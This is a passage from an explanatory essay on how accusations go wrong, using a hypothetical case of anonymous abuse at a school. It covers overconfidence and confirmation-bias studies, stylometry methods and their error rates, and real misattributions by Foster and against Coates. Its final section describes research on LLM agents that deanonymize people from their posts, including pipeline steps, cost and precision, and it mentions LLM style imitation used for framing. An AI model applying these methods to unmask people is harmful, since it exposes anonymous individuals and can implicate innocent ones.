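Cole has pleaded not guilty to all charges. In December 2026 he was still in jail, with his trial due to start on 16 February 2027, according to The Blaze's *Brian Cole has languished in prison for a full year*. Prosecutors say that he confessed to the FBI on the day of his arrest. His lawyers want the court to exclude the confession, arguing that he is autistic and that agents coerced him, according to The Blaze's *Feds used 'psychological' coercion to strong-arm confession out of autistic J6 pipe* (2026). In November 2026 the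 government told the court that he had also admitted the crime to his parents on a recorded call from jail. His father called that claim "absolutely false" in an interview for FOX 5 DC's *Parents of accused Jan. 6 pipe bomber speak out after government claims*.

An acquittal for Cole would not revive the case against Kerkhoff, though some of his supporters, including Baker, still believe she was the bomber, and his lawyers have hinted at the same argument. Her alibi does not depend on his guilt, and evidence that he is innocent makes everyone else only slightly more likely to be the bomber. It would point to Kerkhoff in particular only if the bomber had to be one of the two, which nobody has shown.

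### More information, more confidence

During the week when Hanna collected evidence against Joel, each item made her surer. Experiments since the 1960s suggest that most people would feel the same, even if the items were worthless.

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people a case study of a young man called Joseph Kidd. Eight were clinical psychologists, 18 were graduate students in psychology and six were advanced undergraduates. The participants first read a few basic facts, such as Kidd's age and job, then about his childhood, then his school and college years, and finally his life in the army and afterwards. At each of these four stages they answered the same 25 questions about his attitudes and typical behaviour, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Each question had five possible answers, so blind guessing would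 get 20% right.

| Information so far | Answers that were right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Plus childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| Plus school and college | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Plus army and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

By the end, the judges thought they were right about half the time, but they were right little more than a quarter of the time. They also became more settled in their views, changing an average of about 13 of their 25 answers after reading about Kidd's childhood but only about eight after the last instalment.

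Paul Slovic, another psychologist, ran a similar test in 1973 with eight experienced horse-race handicappers, people who predict the results of races. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, describes it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Slovic showed the handicappers a list of 88 facts that a racing form might contain about a horse, such as the weight it would carry. Each picked the five facts he would most want to know, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. Slovic gave them those facts from real past races, with the horses' names removed, and had them predict each race four times, once with each set of facts.

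With five facts per horse, the handicappers picked the winner about one time in six, and their confidence was about right. With 40 facts they did no better on average, but their confidence rose from just under 20% to over 30%. Two of the eight became more accurate, three became less accurate and three stayed the same, but all eight became more confident. They had chosen the facts themselves, so the result can't be explained by someone else giving them useless ones.

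Both experiments have weaknesses. Oskamp's judges all read about one man, and Kidd may have been unusually hard to predict. Slovic tested only eight people and presented the work as a conference paper, so it received less scrutiny than a journal article would have. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting also showed in 1991 that people look overconfident partly because researchers pick tricky questions. Overconfidence practically disappeared when people had to say which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger. Tricky questions might explain some of the gap between 28% and 53% in Oskamp's table, but they explain less well why the gap grew at every stage, since the judges answered the same questions each time.

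In three later studies, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) asked people to predict the results of American college football games from successive batches of statistics. As in the older experiments, confidence rose more than accuracy. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) found that extra information can even make predictions worse. They asked people to predict basketball games from each team's record and the half-time score, and also told half of them the teams' names. Fans who knew the names were more confident but less accurate, because they put less weight on the statistics and tended to back teams they knew.

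Hanna knows a lot about Joel and very little about most of the other pupils. She may give too much weight to what she knows about him, for the same reason the basketball fans did. But none of these experiments involved people under attack, and a frightened person's confidence might rise faster or slower than a football fan's.

### Finding what one expects

The pages about Joseph Kidd arrived in random order, but Hanna went looking for her clues. Confirmation bias affected both what she looked for and how she read what she found.

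Trained examiners are prone to this too. In 2004 the FBI linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. A computer had searched a database of tens of millions of people and returned 20 similar prints, including his. In a search that large, some innocent person's print is likely to look very similar. The Spanish police then matched the print to another man, and the FBI apologised. In 2006 the US Justice Department's inspector general found that the examiners, after seeing features in Mayfield's clear prints, had begun to find them in the blurred one from Madrid and had then counted them as further points of agreement.

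Dror, Charlton and Péron tested the influence of expectations directly that same year. They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match years earlier. The experts didn't recognise the prints and believed they were from the Mayfield error. Only one still called the same prints a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one said there was too little information to decide. Five experts are too few to show how often this happens, and the false hint was a strong one.

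Hanna's clues are much vaguer than fingerprints, and she knows which answer she expects. Even if she reads every clue correctly, she can mislead herself by remembering only the ones that fit. Suppose she compares Joel with the sender on 12 small habits, such as a favourite emoji or the hour he is usually online. Each habit would fit the real sender 80% of the time and an innocent pupil 40% of the time. Each fit then doubles the odds that Joel is the sender. Each mismatch divides those odds by three, because it would happen 20% of the time if he were the sender and 60% if he were innocent.

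Suppose that nine of the habits fit and three don't, that all 12 are independent, and that Joel starts with a 5% chance of being guilty. If Hanna tells her friends only about the nine that fit, they will calculate a 96% chance that he is guilty. With all 12, they will calculate about 50%.

She could protect herself by writing down the habits and what would count for and against Joel before she checks them, and then keeping every result. A check isn't a test if she already knows it will make her surer whatever the result.

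### When another clue helps

Extra evidence makes an accusation more accurate when it would look different if the suspect were innocent and when it adds information the accuser hasn't already used. Oskamp's judges learned a lot about Joseph Kidd, but apparently little that was relevant to the 25 questions.

Suppose Hanna puts the chance that Joel is the author at 49%, as before, based on the chemistry lesson and the style of the messages. She then learns that the abuse stopped for nine days while he was in hospital without a phone, and began again the evening he got it back. If that pattern is 18 times more likely when he is the author than when he isn't, his odds become 324 to 19, or 94%. The arithmetic is the same as when she counted the style twice, but this time the answer is right because a gap in the messages has nothing to do with how he writes. She would still need to check what else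 happened in those nine days. If it was half-term, the sender may have stopped because school was closed, and the gap would be just as likely whoever the author was.

The evidence prosecutors have described against Cole shows how hard it can be to decide which items are separate. They allege that he bought parts like those in the bombs, that his phone was in the area around the right time, and that a licence-plate reader recorded his car nearby. Shops, a phone company and a camera would have created these records long before anyone suspected him, so the suspicion can't have produced them.

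But the phone and car evidence overlap. A man who drove into central Washington that evening for an innocent reason would probably have left both traces, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone. Baker has suggested that Cole was making food deliveries. If he was, both traces would be much weaker evidence, although Volpe points out that deliveries would have left electronic records and that nobody has produced any.

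A delivery job wouldn't explain the purchases. But some of the parts are ordinary hardware, and Cole allegedly bought them months or years before the bombing. Their weight as evidence depends on how many other people in the area had bought the same combination. If the judge admits the alleged confession, the jury will also have to decide how much weight to give it. Unlike the shop and phone records, it came from an interrogation by agents who already suspected him.

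## Identifying an author by writing style

The program that flagged Joel and its error rates were imaginary. Real programs of this kind use stylometry, which means measuring features of writing to infer who wrote a text. They often work well when comparing two novels but much worse when comparing ten abusive messages with a pupil's homework, and they can identify an innocent person as the author with no sign that the result is wrong.

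### What the programs measure

Hanna noticed an odd insult, but stylometry relies more on choices so small that writers rarely think about them. Juola, who writes authorship software at Duquesne University, notes in *Rowling and "Galbraith"* that a salad fork can be described as "on", "at" or "to" the left of the plate, or "to the left side" of it. Juola knows of no social or mental difference that explains which phrase people choose, but each person tends to keep choosing the same one.

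Many of these habits involve very common words. Almost every text contains "the", "of" and "by", so a program can compare how often two people use them even when they write about different subjects. In the 1960s Mosteller and Wallace studied the Federalist Papers, a set of American political essays from the 1780s, and found that James Madison used "by" about twice as often as Alexander Hamilton.

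Other programs count character sequences, which are overlapping strings of three or four letters, spaces or punctuation marks. "Colour" contains "col", "olo", "lou" and "our", while "color" contains "col", "olo" and "lor", so the counts reflect spelling. They also reflect word endings, emoticons and the subject, because a text about biology contains "bio" many times.

Punctuation also helps identify an author. Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, updated September 2026) describes an experiment in which eight Dutch literature students wrote nine texts each. A program then had to decide which of two students had written a text. It was right 81.5% of the time using 60 common grammatical words, and 88.1% using 50 such words and eight punctuation marks. A phone that adds capitals and full stops automatically would weaken this clue in Hanna's case.

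Syntax, the way words combine into sentences, takes more work to measure. A program may label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, then count sequences of labels. Wang points out that syntactic features did worse on three of four tasks in a 2018 study often cited to support researchers' hope that syntax depends less on topic than vocabulary does. He thinks no family of features is consistent within one person's writing, different between people and unaffected by circumstances.

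### How Burrows's Delta picks a name

The literary scholar John Burrows introduced a simple method called Delta in 2001. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* reports that he demonstrated it on verse by 25 English Restoration poets, using the 150 most frequent words in the whole collection. An invented example with four words and three pupils shows the arithmetic. The figures are uses per 1,000 words, and the averages come from the whole year group's schoolwork.

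| | the | and | but | just |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-group average | 50 | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| Standard deviation (typical spread between pupils) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Abusive messages | 40 | 35 | 12 | 10 |
| Joel | 45 | 35 | 10 | 8 |
| Ana | 55 | 25 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 60 | 30 | 6 | 8 |

The program first converts each figure into a z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations. "Just" appears 10 times per 1,000 words in the messages, so its z-score is (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 2. Without this step, "the" would outweigh the other words because people use it so often.

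Next, for each word, the program finds the difference between the messages' z-score and the pupil's, ignoring which is larger. *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* describes Delta as the mean of these differences.

| | the | and | but | just | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | −1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | |
| Joel | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.63 |
| Ana | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.88 |
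| Ben | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1.75 |

Joel has the smallest Delta, so the program names him.

Suppose the sender is Cara, whom Hanna never thought of. Cara uses the four words 42, 34, 12 and 9 times per 1,000, which would give her a Delta of about 0.2. But she isn't in the table, so Joel still comes first. If Hanna removed Joel too, Ben would come first, even though he uses "but" half as often as the sender does. Someone in the table always has the smallest Delta, and the calculation has no step for ruling out everyone.

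Hanna could demand a Delta below some limit before she accepts a name. To set that limit, she would need to know how low Delta usually falls when one person wrote both texts. Methods often look less impressive once a limit is applied. Wang describes a 2020 audit by Barber of a method for attributing early modern plays, which compares how writers move from one grammatical word to the next. Its developers had claimed a success rate of 93.6%, but that figure depended on always choosing the author with the lowest score. When Barber applied the method's own rule for accepting an author, the rate fell to 72.3%, and to 43.8% for Ben Jonson's plays.

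### Do two texts share an author?

If Hanna suspects only Joel, her task is verification. A program can always find similarities between his schoolwork and the messages, but they mean little until someone compares both with the writing of many other people.

The impostors method does this directly. Suppose the program has writing by 200 other teenagers who can't have sent the messages. It checks whether Joel's writing is closer to the messages than any of the other teenagers' writing is, then repeats the check 100 times with different random selections of features. If Joel comes first 90 times, he resembles the sender in a way few of the others do, whereas if he comes first only 10 times, plenty of strangers fit about as well.

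The result depends heavily on who the 200 are. If they are adults reviewing kitchen equipment, almost any pupil at Hanna's school would match the anonymous text better than they do.

Coming first 90 times out of 100 is only a match score, which an analyst has to calibrate by running the method on texts whose authors are known. Suppose the analyst tests 1,000 pairs of texts by the same person and 1,000 pairs by different people from all over the country, and 300 of the same-author pairs but only 20 of the others score about as high as Joel did. Such a score is then 15 times as likely when one person wrote both texts, so the likelihood ratio for Bayes' rule is 15. The analyst then repeats the test with pupils from one school, and 100 of the different-author pairs score that high. Nothing about Joel or the messages has changed, but the ratio falls to 3.

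Researchers in forensic linguistics, which applies the study of language to legal questions, are still working on this conversion. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) is a recent example of this work.

### Accuracy with many candidates

*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) was for years the best-known evidence that writing style could identify anonymous people online. The researchers tested a program on as many as 100,000 candidate authors. Given three posts by one blogger, it ranked the right person first in about 20% of cases, compared with a one in 100,000 chance for a random guess.

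They also let the program abstain. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Narayanan's summary of the work, reports that precision then rose to over 80%, while the share of authors correctly identified fell to 10%. At 80% precision, the program would have made about 12,500 identifications, about 2,500 of them wrong. Every author it had to identify was among the 100,000, and detecting that an author is missing is harder than abstaining when the evidence is thin.

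Wang collects earlier and later comparisons in which the task became harder in some way. The studies used different texts and scores, so only the two figures in the same row can be compared.

| What changed | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 candidates to 145 | about 80% right | about 11% right |
| From 10 candidates to 250, with a newer neural method | 91% right | 72% right |
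| From 10 candidates to 20, asking a language model directly | score of 87 | score of 63 |
| From full texts to 250 characters, two verification methods | 0.97 and 0.92 | 0.73 and 0.51 |
| From an unfamiliar topic to an unfamiliar genre, 21 students | 94% right | 82% right |
| From texts up to a year apart to texts nine or ten years apart | score of 0.90 | score of 0.69 |

The score in the text-length row gives partial credit for abstaining, and guessing would earn about 0.5. So one of those two methods did very well on full texts but only about as well as guessing when given 250 characters.

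### Why ten messages are poor material

Eder found in 2015 that reliably attributing novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian required samples of about 5,000 words. With 1,000-word samples, more than 60% of the attributions were wrong. Ten messages of 20 words each provide only 200 words, a fifth of that smaller sample.

The Delta table shows why so little text can mislead. An average pupil uses "just" six times per 1,000 words, or about once in 200. In 200 words, one extra "just" typed by chance would raise the rate by five per 1,000, which is two and a half standard deviations. On that word alone, this could make the messages look closer to Joel than to Ana.

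Newer verification methods work better on short texts because they learn from huge numbers of examples. *GerAV* (2026) is a German benchmark in which about 60% of the samples in the mixed test set have between 25 and 43 words. On a German verification benchmark from the same year, Wang reports F1 scores that rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect score. The 0.78 is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answers "same author" gets 0.67 if half the pairs in a test share an author.

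Short texts can still help identify an author. In one experiment on tweets with 50 possible authors, where guessing would be right 2% of the time, a neural network was right 54% of the time when it had 50 earlier tweets by each author and 76% when it had 1,000. With 1,000 authors and 200 tweets from each, it was right 36.5% of the time. Someone with a good sample of every suspect's posts could get a useful lead this way, as long as the author was one of the suspects.

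A longer sample wouldn't fix the other problems with Hanna's messages. They are all insults aimed at one girl, and Joel's schoolwork probably contains nothing like that. More than one person may have written them. Some may include lyrics or lines from a video, which reflect someone else's style. And unlike a blogger, someone sending anonymous abuse has a reason to disguise how they write.

### When the topic or the medium changes

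Programs meant to recognise writing style often detect topic instead. In a 2022 experiment, a program scored pairs of Reddit texts to judge whether they had the same author. Its performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.79 when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere on the site, but fell to 0.58 when both authors came from the same conversation.

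Hanna's suspects are much more like people in one conversation than like strangers, because they have the same teachers, use the same jokes and complain about the same homework. A school would therefore be making a mistake if it relied on the 0.79, even though a developer could truthfully advertise it as the test result.

A difference in topic can also hide a true match. In a 2019 test on Reddit texts with mismatched topics, all twelve verification methods performed near chance, and the best scored 0.533.

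There is evidence that some personal style survives a change of subject. A study of two Greek newspaper writers found that four of ten frequent grammatical words varied significantly with the topic. When a program used only 22 measures that seemed unaffected by topic, its accuracy at distinguishing culture articles from politics articles fell from 79.5% to chance, while its accuracy at telling the writers apart fell only from 96% to 93%. Choosing measures carefully therefore helps a good deal, at least with two professional writers and plenty of text.

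A change of medium is at least as much of a problem. When 18 people who had supplied samples of their formal writing typed new essays into a web browser, 12 of 15 common style measures shifted, and their words were simpler and their sentences shorter. Schoolwork and chat messages probably differ even more. If Hanna's friend had to compare the messages with something, it would be better to use other chat messages by Joel and by many of his classmates.

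These effects explain why published accuracy figures vary so much. In 2021 the best entry in PAN, a series of verification contests, reached an AUC of 0.99 on fan fiction by authors who weren't in its training data. The organisers later warned that such results may have created a "false impression" that the problem was almost solved. On a 2026 benchmark covering ten languages and 66 genres, the best of 50 models ranked the true author in its top five only about 26% of the time.

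### How innocent people come to match

Friends pick up each other's phrases. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) raises the possibility that programs that seem to detect individuals are sometimes detecting "style clusters" that many authors share, and that one author can belong to several. If the abusive messages match the way a group of 30 pupils writes when being nasty online, they could seem to match Joel's writing strongly because he is in the group, but they would also match the writing of the other 29.

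A rare phrase shared by two texts doesn't prove that the same person wrote them. In a 2025 study, 18 people each summarised the same text twice, 30 days apart. Everyone produced at least one string of seven to nine characters that appeared in both of their own summaries and in nobody else's. But each string was unique only among those 18 people, and nobody checked whether it would still be unique in a much larger group. The researchers thought that individuality lay in the combination of many ordinary constructions, not in isolated phrases.

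Somebody may also imitate Joel's style on purpose, and AI has made this easier. Wang reports a 2026 study in which a program identified who had written French literary texts with 96.6% accuracy. Language models then imitated the same writers, and the program attributed 66.4% of the imitations to the imitated author. The rate varied a lot between models. For imitations of Proust, it was 84.4% with one of Mistral's models and 49% with one of OpenAI's.

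When someone is being framed, each of those successes is a false match. Imitations of Joel might be less convincing, because a teenager's chat history is a much smaller sample than the works of Proust, which the models had probably been trained on. But the imitations wouldn't need to be very good if only Hanna and her friends were judging them.

A sender who only wants to hide can ask a chatbot to rewrite each message. In another 2026 study, heavy rewriting cut a program's accuracy on blogs by 66.5 percentage points, and a simple grammar corrector cut it by 15. So if the program doesn't flag Joel, Hanna can count that in his favour only to the extent that the sender was writing naturally.

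### J.K. Rowling and Robert Galbraith

In July 2013 the Sunday Times revealed that J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. People often cite the case as a success for stylometry. Juola, who did one of the newspaper's two analyses, has described what he found.

He agreed to help if the newspaper gave him a text that was definitely Rowling's and comparable texts by other people. He got one novel each by Rowling, Ruth Rendell, P.D. James and Val McDermid, who had written in similar genres at around the same time. He then split *The Cuckoo's Calling* into 11 sections and, for each of four kinds of feature, checked which of the four novels each section resembled most.

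| Feature | Sections closest to Rowling | Sections closest to others |
|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | James 5 |
| The 100 most common words | 4 | McDermid 4, James and Rendell 3 between them |
| Sequences of four characters | 3 | McDermid 8 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | McDermid 2 |

Rowling won 22 of the 44 comparisons. The test of character sequences, which Juola says has proved very accurate in other work, pointed to McDermid. An analyst who had run only that test might have wrongly named her.

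Juola called the results "mixed" but thought they pointed strongly to Rowling, because she came first or second on all four tests. He estimated that a randomly chosen author would have a one in 16 chance of doing the same. He admitted that this assumed the tests were independent, which is doubtful because they all measure the same pages. Even if the estimate is right, about 60 of every 1,000 novelists would do as well as Rowling. One reader of his post asked how likely it was that some other English-language writer would have matched better than she did, which can't be determined from four novels.

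An anonymous tip on Twitter made Rowling a serious candidate. A partner at her law firm had told the secret to his wife's best friend, who posted it. The friend knew who wrote the book, so the tip was independent of its style. Juola learned of the tip only afterwards, from the newspapers, so it could not have biased his analysis. *The Authorship Algorithm* (James, 2013) quotes him as saying that the person who truly violated Rowling's privacy was the tipster, since nobody can feasibly check every author who might have written a book.

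The Sunday Times then asked Rowling's agent, and Rowling confirmed it within a day. Juola wrote that without her confession, scholars could have argued about such evidence for decades.

### Donald Foster and the online poster

Donald Foster, a literature professor at Vassar College, was probably the most famous literary detective of the 1990s. In 1996 he named the journalist Joe Klein as the anonymous author of *Primary Colors*, a novel about a presidential campaign. Smithsonian Magazine's *Don Foster Has a Way With Words* reports that Foster compared writing samples from 35 possible authors. Klein denied writing the novel for five months, until the evidence became overwhelming.

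The following year Foster took an interest in the murder of JonBenét Ramsey, a six-year-old girl in Colorado. Somebody calling themselves "Jameson" had posted hundreds of comments about the case online and seemed to know a lot about the family. According to CBS News' *Key Words In The Ransom Note*, Foster analysed the comments and decided that Jameson was the girl's 20-year-old half-brother. In June 1997 he wrote to a literary agent that he had solved the crime and that the prime suspect was the half-brother, whom police had cleared three months earlier.

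Jameson was in fact Sue Bennett, a 47-year-old housewife in North Carolina who had become fascinated by the case. She told CBS she was devastated that her words had led Foster to imagine a killer.

Foster had plenty of Bennett's posts to work with, but he seems to have considered the wrong set of possible writers. A stranger who spends hours every day reading about a murder can sound like an insider, and Foster couldn't have compared the posts with Bennett's ordinary writing because he didn't know she existed. He then concluded that whoever wrote the posts had killed the child. Even if the half-brother had written all of them, discussing the case online wouldn't have proved that he was the murderer.

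In his reply to CBS, Foster said he had been speculating and had "never publicly accused anyone of anything". A private letter does less damage than a post that thousands of people read, but this one couldn't serve as a lead, because it went to a literary agent who had no means of checking the claim.

According to CBS's sources, Foster had also given investigators a report tying JonBenét's mother to the ransom note. The note was about 370 words long, and some of its lines appear to come from films. John Douglas, a former FBI profiler, later wrote that Foster had earlier sent the mother a letter declaring her innocent and staking his reputation on it. In 2008 the local district attorney cleared the family and apologised. Bennett argued that nobody should believe Foster about the mother after his error about her. That error doesn't prove he made another, but it shows that he could be very sure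 and completely wrong, so his confidence was a poor guide to the strength of his evidence.

A detective who admired Foster credited him with 152 correct identifications and no mistakes. That record is hard to test because most anonymous authors never confess. Other scholars did test one of his best-known attributions. Foster had argued since the 1980s that Shakespeare might have written a 1612 funeral elegy, and by 1995 he was certain. In 2002 a translator of Shakespeare made the case for a younger playwright, John Ford. Foster conceded, saying he had wrongly dismissed Ford as a possibility and hadn't studied his work closely enough.

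### Victoria Coates and "Anonymous"

In September 2018 the New York Times published an unsigned essay by a senior Trump administration official who claimed to be resisting the president from within. Readers began searching officials' speeches for the essay's unusual words, such as "lodestar". Shlomo Argamon, a professor who has studied forensic linguistics, told Motherboard, a technology site, that trying to name someone from a word or two was "entirely useless". The essay's author published a book, *A Warning*, in November 2019.

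A month later, an unsigned 15-page memo called "Identity of Anonymous" reached the White House chief of staff. The Independent's *Top Trump adviser had colleague exiled from White House* relays Politico's report that, according to three sources, the trade adviser Peter Navarro had prepared it. The memo described the author as a woman with several children, an experienced writer and a Middle East expert. It didn't name Victoria Coates, the deputy national security adviser, but gave enough detail to identify her.

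Navarro also analysed the book's language, aiming to compare the resulting profile with a list of suspects, according to a Daily Beast report quoted in Political Wire's *Peter Navarro Hunts for 'Anonymous'* (2020).

The chief of staff reportedly said he had no time for the memo, but Coates still lost her White House post. Colvin (2020) reported the move on 20 February in *Amid 'Anonymous' fallout, National Security Council adviser reassigned*. An official later told Politico there was "no question" that the memo had caused the move.

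That April, Sperry (2020) reported in *Coates Linguistic Fingerprints Appear to Match Those of Anonymous* that White House investigators had concluded from writing samples alone that Coates was Anonymous. The investigators wouldn't share their analysis in detail, so his outlet, RealClearInvestigations, made its own comparison. It listed dozens of words and phrases that both Anonymous and Coates had used, including "albeit", "robust", "coherent", "lament" and "a cautionary tale". Sperry accepted that no single example was conclusive, but argued that so many parallels were unlikely to be a coincidence.

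So many shared words would be unlikely only if other people's books contained fewer. Coates had published several books and dozens of columns, and any two well-read people who write that much will share many uncommon words. Sperry noted that both writers had habits common to the foreign policy field, so many of her colleagues would probably have matched too. The article didn't compare her with any other official. It also listed only words that both writers used, and left out words that one used often and the other never used.

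The search for similarities included matches as weak as the word "sextant." *A Warning* describes people using their values as a sextant. Coates had used the word more than ten years earlier, in a study of Pompeii, for the actual instrument a surveyor used to make a map.

Unlike Hanna, the people who accused Coates had book-length texts. Juola had them too, but he refused to start without other authors for comparison, and he reported the results that suggested Rowling was not the author.

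Several people told the accusers they were wrong. RealClearInvestigations' *Here's 'Anonymous,' Trump Aides Say, and How They Outed Her* (2020) quoted a former superior who called the idea that Coates was Anonymous "preposterous". Axios' *First look* (2020) carried a denial from Coates, and her lawyer pointed out there that the literary agency representing Anonymous had also denied it. A suspect's own denial is weak evidence, as Klein's showed. The agency might also have lied to protect its client, but it knew who the author was and could have declined to comment.

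On 28 October 2020 Miles Taylor, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, announced that he was Anonymous. The Times and his publisher confirmed it. RealClearInvestigations added a note to its article that his announcement conflicted with its reporting.

### What a responsible report includes

Grant says authorship analysts need to catch up with three changes in forensic science. Examiners now recognise that knowing about a case can bias them, and they have begun to demand studies that test whether a method works. They also now try to say how much better the evidence fits one explanation than another, and leave it to a court to decide who did it.

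Wang adds conditions about the texts themselves. Applied to Hanna's messages, their advice would require a report to cover at least these points:

- why the analyst believes that one person wrote all the messages, and that nobody edited or rewrote them
- who chose the candidates, and what evidence there is that the sender is among them
- how much text there was, and how closely Joel's samples match it in subject, medium and date
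- what the analyst knew about the suspicion before starting
- how often the same procedure gave wrong answers on texts of known authorship that were as short and as similar as these
- how well the features fit Joel and how well they fit other plausible senders, including the features that don't fit him

Error rates are easy to misunderstand. Grant argues that researchers should validate the procedure for the particular question in a case, because showing that a system works in general isn't enough. If a program is 95% accurate on newspaper columns, its accuracy on teenage insults is still unknown.

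Critics doubt that the field belongs in court. Shim's law journal article, *Forensic Linguistics*, asks whether it is "science or fiction" and suggests that using linguistics as evidence may raise more questions than it answers. *Who Wrote This?*, in the Washington University Law Review, defends the field against such doubts. It accepts that reliability is essential and argues that the best ways to guarantee it are to test for validity and measure error rates. Authorship analysis is well suited to such testing because the supply of texts by known authors is almost unlimited.

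That is a good answer for methods that have been tested this way under realistic conditions. It doesn't apply to Foster's reading of Jameson or RealClearInvestigations' word list, since neither came with an error rate. Even a tested method may not settle every case. Given 200 words of abuse, samples from a different medium and no evidence that the sender is a pupil, a careful analyst would most likely tell Hanna that the writing can't show who sent the messages.

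## Identifying a person with AI

Stylometry measures how people write. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can read, write, search and explain its answers, can also use what people reveal about themselves. If an anonymous blogger mentions that she works nights in a hospital pharmacy, that her town flooded last spring and that her daughter plays the harp, she may be the only person who fits, regardless of her writing style.

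Researchers have tested LLMs on hundreds of people at a time, and the best systems are often right. But in most of these tests, the LLM has to work out who wrote something, and the writers left plenty of clues. Hanna would instead ask an LLM whether Joel sent a few short messages that contain almost no clues about their sender.

### From posts to a name

Lermen and colleagues divide the work into four steps. For the blogger, they would go roughly like this:

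1. The system reads her posts and lists the facts it finds in them, such as her job, her town and her daughter's harp.
2. It searches the web, or a collection of profiles, for people who roughly fit, and keeps a shortlist.
3. It compares the people on the shortlist with the posts and picks the best fit.
4. It states how confident it is, and gives no name if the confidence is below some threshold.

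A system can go wrong in the first step by mistaking a joke for a fact. It can also go wrong in the search, which can only find people with public profiles. If the blogger has no profile but another pharmacist in the town does, the other pharmacist may end up at the top of the shortlist, just as the most visible namesakes received the threats in the Cornell case.

A skilled investigator would notice the same clues, as the researchers point out, but LLMs make the work much cheaper. Their agent, an LLM that searches the web by itself, cost $1 to $4 per profile and took minutes to do what might take a person hours. At that price, a worried parent could run it on every anonymous account that had been rude to their child.

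### How often the names were right

The researchers tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent the summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest.

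They also ran three smaller tests:

| People to identify | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 90% |
| 25 academics on Reddit | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| 36 people discussing careers on Reddit | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 33 scientists in redacted interviews | 9 | 2 | 82% |

The last row is less certain than the others. The scientists had talked to an AI interviewer about their work, and nobody outside the company that published the interviews had a list of who they were. The agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names to be correct and noticed that the other two people's academic profiles contradicted the interviews. In a plain-language account, Lermen and colleagues note that there is no answer key for real deanonymization. Hanna wouldn't have one either for checking a name an AI system gave her.

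The researchers also built a matching pipeline that follows the four steps in a fixed order, which makes it easier to study than an agent searching freely. It started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With a threshold strict enough for 99% precision, it correctly matched 45.1% of the profiles, or about 445, and got four or five others wrong. An older method, adapted from a famous attack on anonymous film ratings, matched 0.1% at the same precision.

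Most of the improvement came from having an LLM compare the candidates. Using only the search step and taking the most similar account gave a recall of 4.4% at 99% precision.

Recall fell less than one might expect as the candidate pool grew. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% with 1,000 accounts and 55.2% with 89,000, though the pool always included the right account.

### The people tested were easy to find

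People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't hiding their identity, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are probably easier to identify than the average user, even after an LLM has removed the obvious identifiers from their profiles. A commenter on a post by Lermen and colleagues made a similar point and wondered how the results would change for people who were trying to stay anonymous.

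In other tests the researchers split a Reddit user's history into two parts and had the system match them. This avoids relying on people who had published their names, but two halves of one account are more alike than a person's ordinary account and the one they use for abuse.

In one of these tests, the system did much better when it had more material. The researchers separated users' posts in Reddit's main film forum from their posts in smaller film forums, and tried to match the two using only the films discussed. At 90% precision, the system matched 48.1% of users who had mentioned at least ten films in both places, but only 3.1% of those who had mentioned one. Hanna's messages are closer to the one-film case, since they contain little besides insults and a reference to a chemistry lesson.

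The share of people identified is also much lower when they haven't been chosen for being easy to check. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews in the collection that the 33 scientists came from, which also covers other occupations. After several rounds of checking, they considered 43 matches verified, which is 3.4% of the interviews.

Lermen and colleagues argue that their error rate should carry over to real cases better than their success rate. If a profile reveals little, a well-calibrated system should abstain more often rather than guess wrongly more often. I find this convincing for people who say little about themselves but not for people who lie. If the sender has filled the messages with details that point to Joel, the system has plenty of clues, and nothing obvious would make it abstain.

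### When there is nobody to find

In the tests so far, every person had a match that could be found on the web or in the pool. Real searches often have no match. The sender may have no public profile or may not be in the pool.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision. It uses four quantities:

- **π** is the share of cases that have a findable match.
- **TPR** is the share of those cases in which the system names the right person, which is the same as recall.
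- **FMR** is the share of those cases in which it names a wrong person.
- **FPIR** is the share of the cases without a findable match in which it names anybody.

Precision = (π × TPR) ÷ [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

The top line counts the correct names, and the bottom line counts all the names. Suppose a system has a TPR of 45%, an FMR of 0.5% and an FPIR of 1%. These rates are invented, though the first two are close to what the LinkedIn test found at its strictest threshold. In 10,000 cases, it would do the following:

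| Cases with a findable match | Right person named | Wrong person named, though the right one was findable | Someone named when nobody was findable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 2,250 | 25 | 50 | about 97% |
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 450 | 5 | 90 | about 83% |
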